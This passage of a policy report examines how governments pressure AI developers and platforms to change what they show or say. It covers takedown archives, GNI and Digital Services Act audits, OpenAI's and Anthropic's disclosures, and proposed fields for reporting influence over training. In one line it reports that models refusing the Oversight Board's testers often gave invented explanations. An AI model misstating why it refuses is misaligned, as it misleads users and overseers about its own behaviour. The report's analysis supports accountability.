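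The objection about piracy is weaker for government demands. If a ministry has hidden an article about corruption, anyone who thinks the ministry was wrong would count helping readers find it as a benefit of the archive. But the case for hiding addresses is much stronger when they lead to terrorist videos or images of child abuse.

### An archive of letters to AI developers

A takedown request usually names a web address, so outsiders can often check whether the page is gone. A ministry that wants a model to say less about a banned party has no address to give, so its letter is the main evidence of what it wanted. Some demands to platforms are already close to this. In March 2022 the European Commission told Google to remove all content by the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik from its search results, and the public learned of the request because Google sent Lumen a copy. A government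 might similarly ask an AI developer to leave both outlets out of its pretraining data, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had.

An archive for AI could keep Lumen's fields for the sender, recipient, dates, country and action taken, and replace the list of web addresses with the full letter and the developer's reply. Readers could then classify for themselves a letter like the one the state attorneys general sent in December 2025. The public can already read that letter but not the companies' replies, so the replies would be the more valuable addition. Researchers could also use a letter's wording to write test questions on the exact subject it raised.

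Some letters would need redaction. A letter might quote a user's private conversation, or describe a method of making a weapon that officials want the model to stop explaining. Lumen's practice of reserving some details for researchers would suit such cases, as long as the archive gave reasons when it refused access. There would probably be far fewer letters than copyright notices, so staff could read each one before publishing it.

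Phone calls and meetings are a bigger problem because they may leave no document to submit. A developer could file a dated note of the conversation, but that would be the company's own account, and the official might dispute it. Officials who knew their letters would become public might also prefer to phone, and the archive would then miss some of the pressure that people most want to know about.

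Google and Meta could start disclosing government demands about their AI models without a new institution, since both already send government demands to Lumen. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on Lumen's list of contributors. Any developer that joined could automate its submissions, as Twitter did. Twitter's submissions continued for almost six months under an owner who had let the company's own reports lapse, though the company could still switch them off and eventually did.

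## What do independent audits of platforms check?

Lumen holds only the demands that companies choose to send it, so its readers can't tell what a company kept back. An independent auditor might be able to, because they have access to the company's internal records. Accredited assessors examine the companies in the Global Network Initiative every two or three years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to hire an auditor every year. Meta has paid the accounting firm EY to review its enforcement figures, although no law required it to.

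| | Global Network Initiative assessment | Digital Services Act audit | EY's review of Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The company, from an accredited pool | The platform | Meta |
| What the auditor sees | Internal documents and staff, except what the company withholds | Data, systems, staff and premises | Data behind the enforcement figures |
| Standard | Good-faith effort to follow the Initiative's principles, with improvement over time | Compliance with each duty in the Act | Figures fairly stated under Meta's own criteria |
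| What the public can read | The Board's finding and summaries of some cases | The audit report, with redactions | EY's conclusion |
| After a failure | A corrective plan, then possibly a special review | A written response within a month; regulators may also act | Nothing fixed in advance |

### Global Network Initiative assessments

Companies that join the Global Network Initiative (GNI) commit to its principles on free expression and privacy, which cover how they respond when a government wants them to remove content or hand over user data. A new member assesses itself after a year, and outside assessors do the later assessments. According to the Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the company picks an assessor from the accredited pool and negotiates the fee directly.

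The assessor first reviews the company's procedures. For example, the assessor checks whether the company asks governments to put demands in writing and give a legal basis, what it does when an official won't, and whether its policy requires detailed records of all incoming government requests.

The assessor then looks at how the procedures worked in practice, usually through eight case studies. About four concern specific government demands, two on free expression and two on privacy. These should include demands that the company rejected or challenged as well as ones it granted. Each case study covers which agency made the demand, whether the agency followed its own country's law, and whether the company managed to narrow the demand. The assessor relies on original documents and interviews with the people who handled the case.

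Members from outside the companies also propose cases, to keep a company from making itself look good by offering only its boldest refusals. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor must list any rejected proposals and explain why they were rejected.

The company still has a lot of control over the report. It can write the first draft of most of it, including the case studies, which the assessor then verifies. It can withhold documents to protect attorney-client privilege, user privacy or commercial interests, although the assessor must disclose when this materially affected the work. It also sees the draft twice before anyone else and can remove confidential information. Reviewers from the Initiative's membership then read the report through a secure website, where they cannot download or print it, and spend at least an hour questioning the company and the assessor.

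The reviewers' initial finding needs two thirds of the votes and at least half of each membership group, companies included. The company under assessment can't vote, but other companies could probably block a finding against it, just as civil society groups could refuse to clear it. The Initiative's Board makes the final decision on whether the company is making a good-faith effort to implement the principles and is improving over time. This standard is fairly forgiving, because a company could meet it after granting several demands it should have fought, provided its procedures were sound and getting better.

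When an assessor finds a compliance problem, the company must draw up a corrective plan. If it doesn't carry out the plan, the Board can place the company under special review for 120 days and extend that period.

The Global Network Initiative's latest round of company assessments with its own public report took place in 2021 and 2022. Based on largely confidential information, the Board concluded that the assessed companies were making good-faith efforts, according to the Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists the eleven companies assessed in the previous round, in 2018 and 2019: Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Verizon Media, the equipment maker Nokia and six telecoms groups (Millicom, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia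 and Vodafone). The Initiative scheduled a further round in three groups between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. Under its current rules, the findings go in its annual reports.

At least one prominent member has left the Initiative over this secrecy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures. It argued that companies under US secrecy orders couldn't tell the other members what the government had made them do, and it doubted that any audit would find out. Three months later, the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of attorney-client privilege had limited what assessors could see. Without confidentiality, though, companies would probably not let outsiders read their correspondence with a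 security ministry. The public has to decide how far to trust the judgement of assessors who have seen only some of the evidence.

### Yearly audits under EU law

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous year, can't serve it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, systems, staff and premises.

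For each duty in the Act, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to respond and can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has audited some of the platforms itself, so it isn't neutral about how well the system works, but anyone can check its totals against the published audits.

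| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every platform fails its audit overall but passes on most of its duties, so readers learn very little from the overall opinion. In 2025 X got no negative conclusion on any duty, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025, apparently with the same auditor. Part of the increase may come from KPMG's method, which applied the auditor's single opinion on each article of the law to every duty within that article.

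There are no totals yet for the 2026 round. Platforms had not published all of their reports by 1 December (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). One published audit, by FTI Consulting, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

### Disputes over method

Auditors often decline to judge a platform on the matters where it is most likely to have broken the law. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) counts fourteen provisions on which EY reached no conclusion for Facebook in the first round. EY explained that the Commission was investigating Meta and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip auditing a duty because a regulator is also investigating it, and that scrutiny matters most in those areas.

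When FTI Consulting audited X, it reached conclusions despite an open Commission investigation, including negative ones on how X carried out its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired a different firm for the next round, BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. X could have had other reasons for the change, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor. But if a platform can replace a critical auditor this easily, other auditors may be more reluctant to criticize.

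An auditor that criticizes a platform can also be wrong. According to Zornetta, FTI found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, but the Commission had preliminarily found that it did not.

Another dispute is about whose definitions the auditor applies. Holznagel found that EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not offer legal interpretations. So in its Facebook audit, EY repeated the wording of the law and added Meta's own definition of a term where there was one. For example, Meta takes "without undue delay" in handling complaints to mean 72 hours. Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. EY described checking that Facebook confirms receipt of notices about illegal content by inspecting "a submission", but did not mention trying different kinds of notice or different accounts.

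The choice of definitions would matter a great deal in an audit of reported government demands. For example, an auditor who accepted Meta's definition of a restriction under local law could approve the count without mentioning that it leaves out referrals.

### Did auditors test the counts of government orders?

Auditors have to check a platform's figures for orders from EU authorities, among other things, and at least one audit found errors in them. According to Zornetta, Deloitte found that Booking.com had published inaccurate figures for orders about unsafe or illegal products, both in total and for each country. Booking.com mostly lists places to stay, so these orders probably had little to do with politics. Still, a large company had miscounted formal orders that the law required it to count.

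Auditors also had trouble confirming other published figures. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the online fashion shop's internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. At LinkedIn, Deloitte couldn't reach a conclusion because the company had no documented list of the systems that produced its figures.

For most platforms, auditors compared samples from the transparency report with internal data. The audit reports tend to describe their methods vaguely, so it is unclear how closely auditors looked at government orders. Few auditors compared the transparency reports with the EU's public database, where platforms have to file a reason for each moderation decision.

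It's also unclear whether the reports are becoming more reliable. KPMG puts the share of negative conclusions on the main reporting duty at roughly 31% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. But Zornetta's table for 2024 lists only three failures among 19 services, or about 16%, which would mean the results got slightly worse in 2025.

### What EY certified for Meta

In May 2022 Meta published the result of EY's review of its Community Standards Enforcement Report, a regular account of how Meta enforces its rules. The report gives figures such as how many posts Meta acted on for hate speech and how many of those it found before any user complained. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to its stated criteria and that they were fairly stated in all material respects.

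This finding is useful because outsiders had no way to check those numbers. But EY didn't certify that Meta's rules were sensible or that its moderators had applied them correctly to each post. The review also didn't cover Meta's separate report on content restricted under local law, so it doesn't show how many government demands Meta received.

Figures that an auditor has approved can still hide a police referral. The London drill removals, for example, belong in the enforcement figures as ordinary violations of Meta's rules. The total would be right, but a reader could not tell from it that the police were involved.

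### Accuracy and completeness

Checking that a company recorded every demand (completeness) is much harder than checking that it counted the recorded demands correctly (accuracy).

Suppose an AI developer reports that it received 100 government demands last year. An auditor finds 100 entries in the developer's log and confirms the country, date and outcome of each from the original letter. But in March an official also phoned the developer's head of policy and asked for softer answers about a border dispute. The head of policy agreed and nobody recorded the call, so the true number is 101. The audit would have produced the same result if there had been thirty such calls.

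Checking a larger sample of logged demands doesn't reveal the ones a platform failed to log. Suppose an auditor draws 100 entries at random from a log of many thousands and finds no errors. If 3% of the entries were wrong, a sample that size would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%. But an unlogged call can't appear in the sample, so a clean result is just as likely if the company failed to log 500 calls as if it logged every one.

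To test whether the log is complete, an auditor has to start from evidence outside it. A financial auditor who suspects that a shop is hiding sales can check the accounts for each delivery note from the warehouse. The researchers who checked Twitter's figures similarly started from the hidden posts.

A government's own records can serve the same purpose. London's police told the Oversight Board how many requests about drill music they had sent Meta, so an auditor could ask the police for the list and look for each request in Meta's files. Such records can also be wrong. The police later had to correct their total for requests to all companies.

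The Global Network Initiative's assessments include a weak test of whether a company's records of government requests are complete. Outside members can propose a case they heard about from users or journalists, and if the company has no record of it, the assessor has found a gap. The assessor also asks whether company policy requires staff to record every request, although staff may not follow it.

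AI developers would be harder to test in this way than platforms. A platform has to record that a post is hidden in Turkey in order to hide it there, so an auditor can trace the post back to the demand. A developer's training records may show only that staff wanted the model to be more cautious about a subject, not that a ministry had asked for it. The auditor would need to read emails and calendars and interview staff, and might still miss a phone call that neither side disclosed.

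When a company reports zero demands, as OpenAI did for EU orders in 2025, an auditor has nothing to sample. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will need a yearly audit too. Its auditor could search the company's legal correspondence for orders that staff failed to count. But OpenAI could leave out a phone call from a minister's adviser and still pass the audit.

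## What do AI developers disclose today?

AI developers disclose a fair amount about government requests for user data, but very little about government attempts to change what models say. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to compare because neither has an older platform business with its own content removal figures. The legal requests section of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, last updated in July 2026, covers only user data. OpenAI's equivalent page also has no entry for requests to change what ChatGPT says.

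| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for user data | Half-yearly counts | Half-yearly counts |
| Orders from EU authorities | Reported none for 2024 or 2025 | Publishes an EU report on parts of Claude.ai |
| Demands to change a model's answers | No regular count | No regular count |
| Policy on demands for user data | Covers legal requirements, emergencies and notice to users | Rejects vague or overly broad requests and usually notifies users |
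| Policy on demands about answers | Promises a notice when the law changes an answer in its consumer products | None in its section on legal requests |

### Demands for user data

OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous half-year. The 794 comprised 620 non-content, 146 content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the earlier period the company handed over data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests.

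Users who worry about police reading their conversations can learn something from these numbers, but none of them concerns outputs. If a ministry had persuaded OpenAI in March to make ChatGPT avoid discussing a banned party, all three figures for 2026 would be the same.

Even for user data, the US government limits how precisely companies can report national security requests. OpenAI could report only that it received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports after a one-year delay, gave a range of 0 to 99 for 2024.

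The companies' policies for answering data requests are fairly detailed. Anthropic discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, except in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. It tells affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or the emergency is serious enough, and it encourages agencies to approach a business customer directly. These rules are suited to requests about a particular account holder, whom the company can notify. A request to change a model's answers about an election affects everyone who asks about that election, so companies would have to write a policy on such requests almost from scratch.

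Neither company's explanation of content moderation provides the missing information. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that the company may close accounts, stop users from sharing content or block search results, and that it considers legal requirements. The document gives no figures for government requests.

### OpenAI's published zeros

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 17 February to 31 December 2024 records no requests from EU member states under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, which concerns orders to act against illegal content, or Article 10, which concerns orders to provide information about users. OpenAI also reported no orders of either kind for 2025.

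OpenAI's count of zero Article 10 orders is a little surprising, because ChatGPT had passed 120 million users in the EU by late 2025 and governments worldwide sent OpenAI 309 requests for user data in the second half of that year. OpenAI doesn't break the 309 down by country. Either no EU authority sent any of them, or some did and OpenAI didn't class them as Article 10 orders. In the second case, the zero would reflect a legal definition more than a lack of interest from European police.

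In its EU figures for 2025, OpenAI enters a zero where nothing happened and leaves a field blank if it doesn't apply, so readers can tell "none received" from "not counted".

The order in which OpenAI checks content also affects what its figures show. According to its 2024 report, the company first judges user content under its own terms, and considers the law only if the content passes and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. So if an official complains about a conversation that a user has shared publicly, OpenAI may well remove it as an ordinary breach of its terms. If the official used the public reporting form, OpenAI would presumably count the complaint as an ordinary notice.

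According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of its Claude.ai service fall within the Act, and the figures leave out the rest. The company describes how it trains its models to avoid harmful answers, but only as background, because these protections also apply to parts of the service outside the Act. It adds that the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. A government request to change how Claude is trained would therefore have no obvious place in the figures.

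### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in EU law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the Act's threshold of 45 million.

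ChatGPT had enough users, but the Act predates mainstream chatbots, and people disagreed about whether an assistant that writes its own answers is a search engine. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the Commission settled the matter by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves, synthesises and presents information, some of it from the web.

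OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply. It will have to report twice a year instead of once, assess its service's risks to society every year, and pay for the yearly audit. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI could be fined if it breaks the rules, for example by failing to remove illegal content. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the decision to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. One is presumably how far the duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

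The designation will give the public more frequent, audited figures on formal orders from member states. But it also gives the Commission a new way to press OpenAI, since Commission officials will discuss risk measures with the company and can open investigations. The figures on orders would not include any informal suggestions these officials make.

### Companies that run both platforms and models

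Google, Meta and X (whose owner also controls the chatbot Grok) already count demands to remove content, but these counts may not include demands about their chatbots. Google sorts its figures by product, so a request about Gemini would be visible only if Google lists Gemini separately. Meta's count covers posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram, not its models' answers.

Grok replies to people in public posts on X, which X could withhold like any other post. But if a government persuaded Grok's developer to train it differently, the figures in X's transparency reports would not change.

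An ordinary search removal can also affect a chatbot indirectly. If Google delists a news article in France at the government's request, a chatbot that relies on Google's results may no longer find it for users there. The same could happen with Microsoft, which runs both the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant. A removal report would record the change to the search engine but not the effect on the chatbot.

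Readers may learn more from the Chinese state than from a Chinese developer about what officials asked of a particular model, as the regulator's announcement about BaiChuan's training data showed.

### OpenAI's promise to label local changes

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) contains the most specific promise about government influence on answers. The policy covers localisation, which means adapting a model to one country's language, laws and culture. OpenAI promises that if ChatGPT omits something because of a legal requirement, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

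OpenAI also promises that localisation will not change "the substance or balance of facts presented", though it may change a model's language or tone. If OpenAI keeps to this, a user in a country that bans criticism of its king would at least know that the law had shortened the answer. By contrast, when models refused requests from the Oversight Board's testers, the explanations they gave were often invented.

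These notices would be less informative than those Meta now sends. OpenAI promises to state the reason for an omission, but not to name the authority that asked for it. Each notice also reaches only one user, so the notices wouldn't show how many requests a country made or how many answers those requests changed. The promise also covers only omissions required by law. If a minister's adviser asked for an omission without citing a law, the policy wouldn't clearly oblige OpenAI to disclose it.

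Some kinds of influence are also hard to label. When an output filter blocks an answer about a jailed dissident, the software can easily show a message in its place. But if post-training on thousands of sample answers has taught the model to describe a government more warmly, its word choices shift slightly throughout the answer, and there is no single sentence to label. If the slant comes from state media in the pretraining data, OpenAI may not know it is there.

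The policy's commitments on notices and balance apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, encouraged businesses and organisations that use the models to follow the same principles but did not require them to.

That version ruled out localisation that overrides the more important rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy states the commitment to balance without repeating the exception, so it is unclear what OpenAI would do if a country's law required a slanted answer rather than a shorter one.

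OpenAI's first example of localisation is much less contentious. It is testing a version of ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities, that follows Estonia's curriculum. According to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*, ChatGPT Edu reaches more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers there. An education ministry that wants lessons to match its curriculum is still a government asking for different answers, though few people would object to this request. It is unclear whether the promise of notices would apply even here, because a school's account belongs to an organisation.

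### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

A harder case became public on the day OpenAI published the policy. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

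OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's own use. People in the UAE would still have the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to adapt to Emirati law, with notices to users. So the consumer product would follow the February policy, but the government's version would fall largely outside it. OpenAI could give a civil servant the monarchy's view of a regional war without a notice and still keep its promise to consumers.

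Some of OpenAI's commitments would still apply. The company says it won't allow any deployment of its models to be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It is debatable whether a chatbot that repeats an official line to officials does either. The case would be stronger if the government put the same chatbot on a public website.

The Emirati version of ChatGPT was to be made through post-training, since OpenAI doesn't retrain the whole model for each country. Unlike changing the global model, this would keep the Emirati line out of other users' answers. But foreign researchers who tested the ordinary ChatGPT would find no trace of it.

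A count of demands might also miss the arrangement. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. The UAE was therefore a customer and, less directly, an investor, and people on both sides could treat its political preferences as product requirements without anyone sending OpenAI a demand.

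It is unclear whether OpenAI ever finished this version. Semafor's account of the political line rests on one unnamed person, who described what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to. The relationship has grown since. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Under one of them, a G42 subsidiary will help bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools for five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

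*Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), a state news agency account, describes a system that helps officials check permit applications, starting with food imports. The account doesn't mention a chatbot with a political line or any restrictions on content. The permit system links each assessment to the government rule behind it, so officials can see why it reached its conclusion. The public has no comparable way to find out whether an Emirati rule or preference affected a chatbot's answer.

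### What published specifications leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents can help expose government influence because readers can compare them with a model's answers. If OpenAI promises objectivity in its document but ChatGPT refuses to criticise one particular king, the refusal looks like either a fault or an undisclosed rule.

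They are much less useful for finding out where a rule came from. One goal of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm. Governments can threaten both kinds of harm, so OpenAI openly allows for their influence in general terms. The Spec's strictest rules also require models to avoid breaking the law. But a user in Istanbul can't tell from such a rule which Turkish law, if any, has changed an answer.

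OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how staff revise the document. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and dozens of people have written parts of it. Most revisions follow public feedback, problems that staff notice, new products or changes in the company's broader policies. Government requests aren't on that list, but legal, policy and global affairs staff all take part, so a government's request could reach the document as a policy change. Someone who compared the old and new versions would see the new wording but couldn't tell that a government had asked for it.

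OpenAI also acknowledges that the document doesn't describe all of the company's training or every distinction in its internal policies. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do, so a mismatch between the document and an answer may just mean that training hasn't caught up.

System prompts leave a different gap in disclosure. OpenAI has promised never to use them to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI can also add instructions to services that other companies build on its models, and those companies may not know the instructions exist. A bank in Dubai, for example, could offer customers an assistant without knowing all the instructions it follows.

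Anthropic links to its system prompts from its Transparency Hub. Publishing them would expose a crude instruction, such as one to avoid discussing a banned political party, but not a preference the model learned in training. Dated copies could also show when the instruction appeared.

Anthropic's main document is a constitution, a set of principles it uses to train Claude. The company says Claude learns to apply these principles through its own reasoning, "rather than simply memorising a list of banned topics". This probably produces better answers than a rigid list would, but it leaves outsiders with no list to search for subjects a government might have added. Human trainers also rate Claude's answers, and separate models called classifiers check conversations for violations, so an answer can change even when the constitution stays the same.

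### What the transparency rankings measure

Two regular assessments compare what AI developers disclose, but neither is designed to uncover government pressure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The companies include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not Microsoft. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria had changed.

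*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. These don't directly address government demands on outputs, though better information about data acquisition could help researchers who look for state media in training text. The quality of the evidence varies between companies. Google, OpenAI, Meta and four others submitted reports on their own models, while the Stanford team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and three more, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A high score would be weak evidence that no government had influenced a company's model.

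The other assessment comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 sources to measure 13 organisations' progress on four practices: sharing information on how people use models, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and violations of the developer's rules, and sharing user feedback. The leading organisations had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three. None of the practices concerns government demands.

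Partnership on AI is concerned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have developers disclose information in private rather than to the public, as when US agencies question a vendor about a model's training.

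## What should a report on influence over training contain?

Existing proposals ask AI developers to tell the public about government demands, but none specifies what an entry in such a report would contain. A developer that retrains a model can't list the posts a ministry wanted removed, as a platform can, so it has to describe the change in some other way.

### Existing proposals

The Oversight Board makes the most direct proposal in its July 2026 study of models' refusals to criticise governments. Developers would disclose and explain how they responded to government requests during training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, which makes up much of post-training), review before release and deployment. They would also publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law. The Board bases this on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights,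 under which companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights.

The Board also wants developers to notify users when a restriction has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. The Board's summary applies this to legal restrictions, company policy, formal requests and informal pressure, but its closing section mentions only legal restrictions. The longer list is better because, under the shorter one, a developer that softened its answers after a threatening letter would not have to notify users, since no law required the change. Businesses and public bodies that build on a model would learn how the developer handles such risks from standard documents, such as the system cards many developers publish with a new model.

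The Global Network Initiative similarly recommends that companies test each demand against human rights law, consider how to push back if it fails, notify affected users where local law permits, and communicate in local languages. It also recommends that they disclose government interventions "where feasible", which leaves each company to decide what is feasible. Its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, a summary for companies, adds that AI safety staff should help assess government demands. This is sensible because people who train models to refuse requests are well placed to notice when a narrow demand would have broad effects.

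The 2024 proposal for *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* barely covers government demands. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to report on 100 indicators, one of which is "Government inquiries". Stanford CRFM defined these to include requests to ban certain content, but a developer could satisfy the indicator with a vague summary or one that covers only requests for user data. None of the six government policies that Bommasani and colleagues examined required this information, and their sample report, assembled from nine developers' real disclosures, has no entry for it.

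*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* no longer includes the indicator. New indicators cover a model's five largest government contracts, the developer's commitments to governments, and differences in its policies between regions. A developer could disclose all of that without disclosing any government demands.

The proposal's design principles are more useful here than its indicators. Bommasani and colleagues credit platforms' reports with gathering and organising information in one place, and some with explaining it. But platforms choose what to include, use different formats and often don't explain how they calculated their figures. So someone other than the developers should write a single list of fields for every developer to use. A developer that won't fill in a field should leave it in the report and, where possible, give a reason. Readers would then know, for example, that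 the developer had a legal basis on file but had chosen not to publish it.

### How a training change differs from a takedown

A change in training doesn't remove any identifiable item. If a developer added a few thousand sample answers to its post-training data, for example, a count of removed items would still be zero. The report therefore has to describe the subject and how the model's behaviour changed, ideally with a few questions and the model's answers before and after the change.

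Retraining a model that people use worldwide changes its answers everywhere, so each entry in the report needs one field for the country that made the demand and another for the countries where answers changed.

Training can also spread a restriction to related subjects. A model that learns from examples to avoid discussing one disputed valley may become cautious about the refugees who left it or about other borders in the region. The Global Network Initiative warns that restricting a model's inputs to restrict its outputs is likely to have disproportionate and unintended consequences, and says that limits on outputs can be narrower. Developers should test neighbouring subjects before and after the change and publish the results. A platform has less need to do this, because withholding one post about the valley doesn't alter other people's posts.

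The change can also affect other companies' products. A travel company that rents the model for its booking assistant would have no reason to read a list of government demands published on the developer's website. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing transparency reports wherever people obtain a model. For Meta's Llama 2, those places included Microsoft's cloud service and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

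Finally, a change may persist in later versions. Developers often reuse training examples, and they use existing models to write training material for new ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes an indicator for whether a company discloses the models that its model derives from, such as a "teacher" model whose outputs it learned from. If the teacher avoids a subject, the student may learn to avoid it too. By then, the original reason for the change may no longer apply, and the people who made the change may have left the company. A platform can lift a restriction on a post by changing its settings, but a developer has to know that an old restriction exists before it can remove it through further training.

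### What should count as a demand

A developer should count a demand whenever a public body, or someone acting for it, tells the developer what a model should or shouldn't say, whether or not the official cites a law and whether or not the developer agrees. The following five cases show where this rule is easy to apply and where it is not enough on its own.

A specific demand is the easiest to report. Missouri's attorney general told four companies that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump unfairly, so each company would count one demand. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* urge companies to challenge abusive removal requests "whether official or informal", and the report should cover both. If officials make several requests in one letter, the report should list the company's decision on each. The state attorneys general asked for 16 changes in their December 2025 letter, and readers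 would learn very little about a company's response from "partly complied".

The count of government demands shouldn't include general laws, because a general law doesn't ask a particular developer for anything. Otherwise, a company operating in 100 countries could report hundreds of demands without having received a single request, and the real requests would be hard to find among them. But leaving laws out entirely would hide China's rules on training data. The report should therefore include a separate, standing list of laws that have led the developer to change a model, with a description of each change and where it applies. If a regulator sends a model back because of its answers about Tibet, that is a specific demand and belongs in the count.

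Some developers may already need such a list. The US government's December 2025 purchasing guidance lets an agency ask a vendor about changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). That covers Chinese rules and Colorado's AI law but not federal rules, which a public list should also include.

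The report should include contract terms that concern what the model says. A government customer can refuse to buy, which may give it more influence than a regulator with a weak law. Routine terms, such as Estonia's request that a school chatbot follow the national curriculum, can be reported as a total. A term that restricts or slants answers on public affairs needs its own entry, even if the developer changes only the customer's version, because the customer might later put that version on a public website. If fifty agencies use the same clause, one entry with the number of contracts is enough. The developer could publish only the clause about answers and keep prices and security details private.

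Developers should date these entries from when the customer first raised the term. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 had been partners since October 2023. Semafor reported their work on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE more than two years later. Partners could discuss political content at any point in such a relationship, perhaps long before anyone signs a contract for a particular product.

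Advice from a government tester is harder to classify, because testers are supposed to find faults and the public would want developers to fix them. If every finding counted as a demand, companies might become less willing to invite testers in. A report should therefore count a tester's advice only when the tester recommends a particular change or makes a smooth release depend on one. The report can group advice about weapons or hacking into totals by subject, but it should give a full entry to advice that affects lawful political speech. Some officials will word a recommendation as a finding to avoid the count, so the developer could also list any change it made to political answers after a government test.

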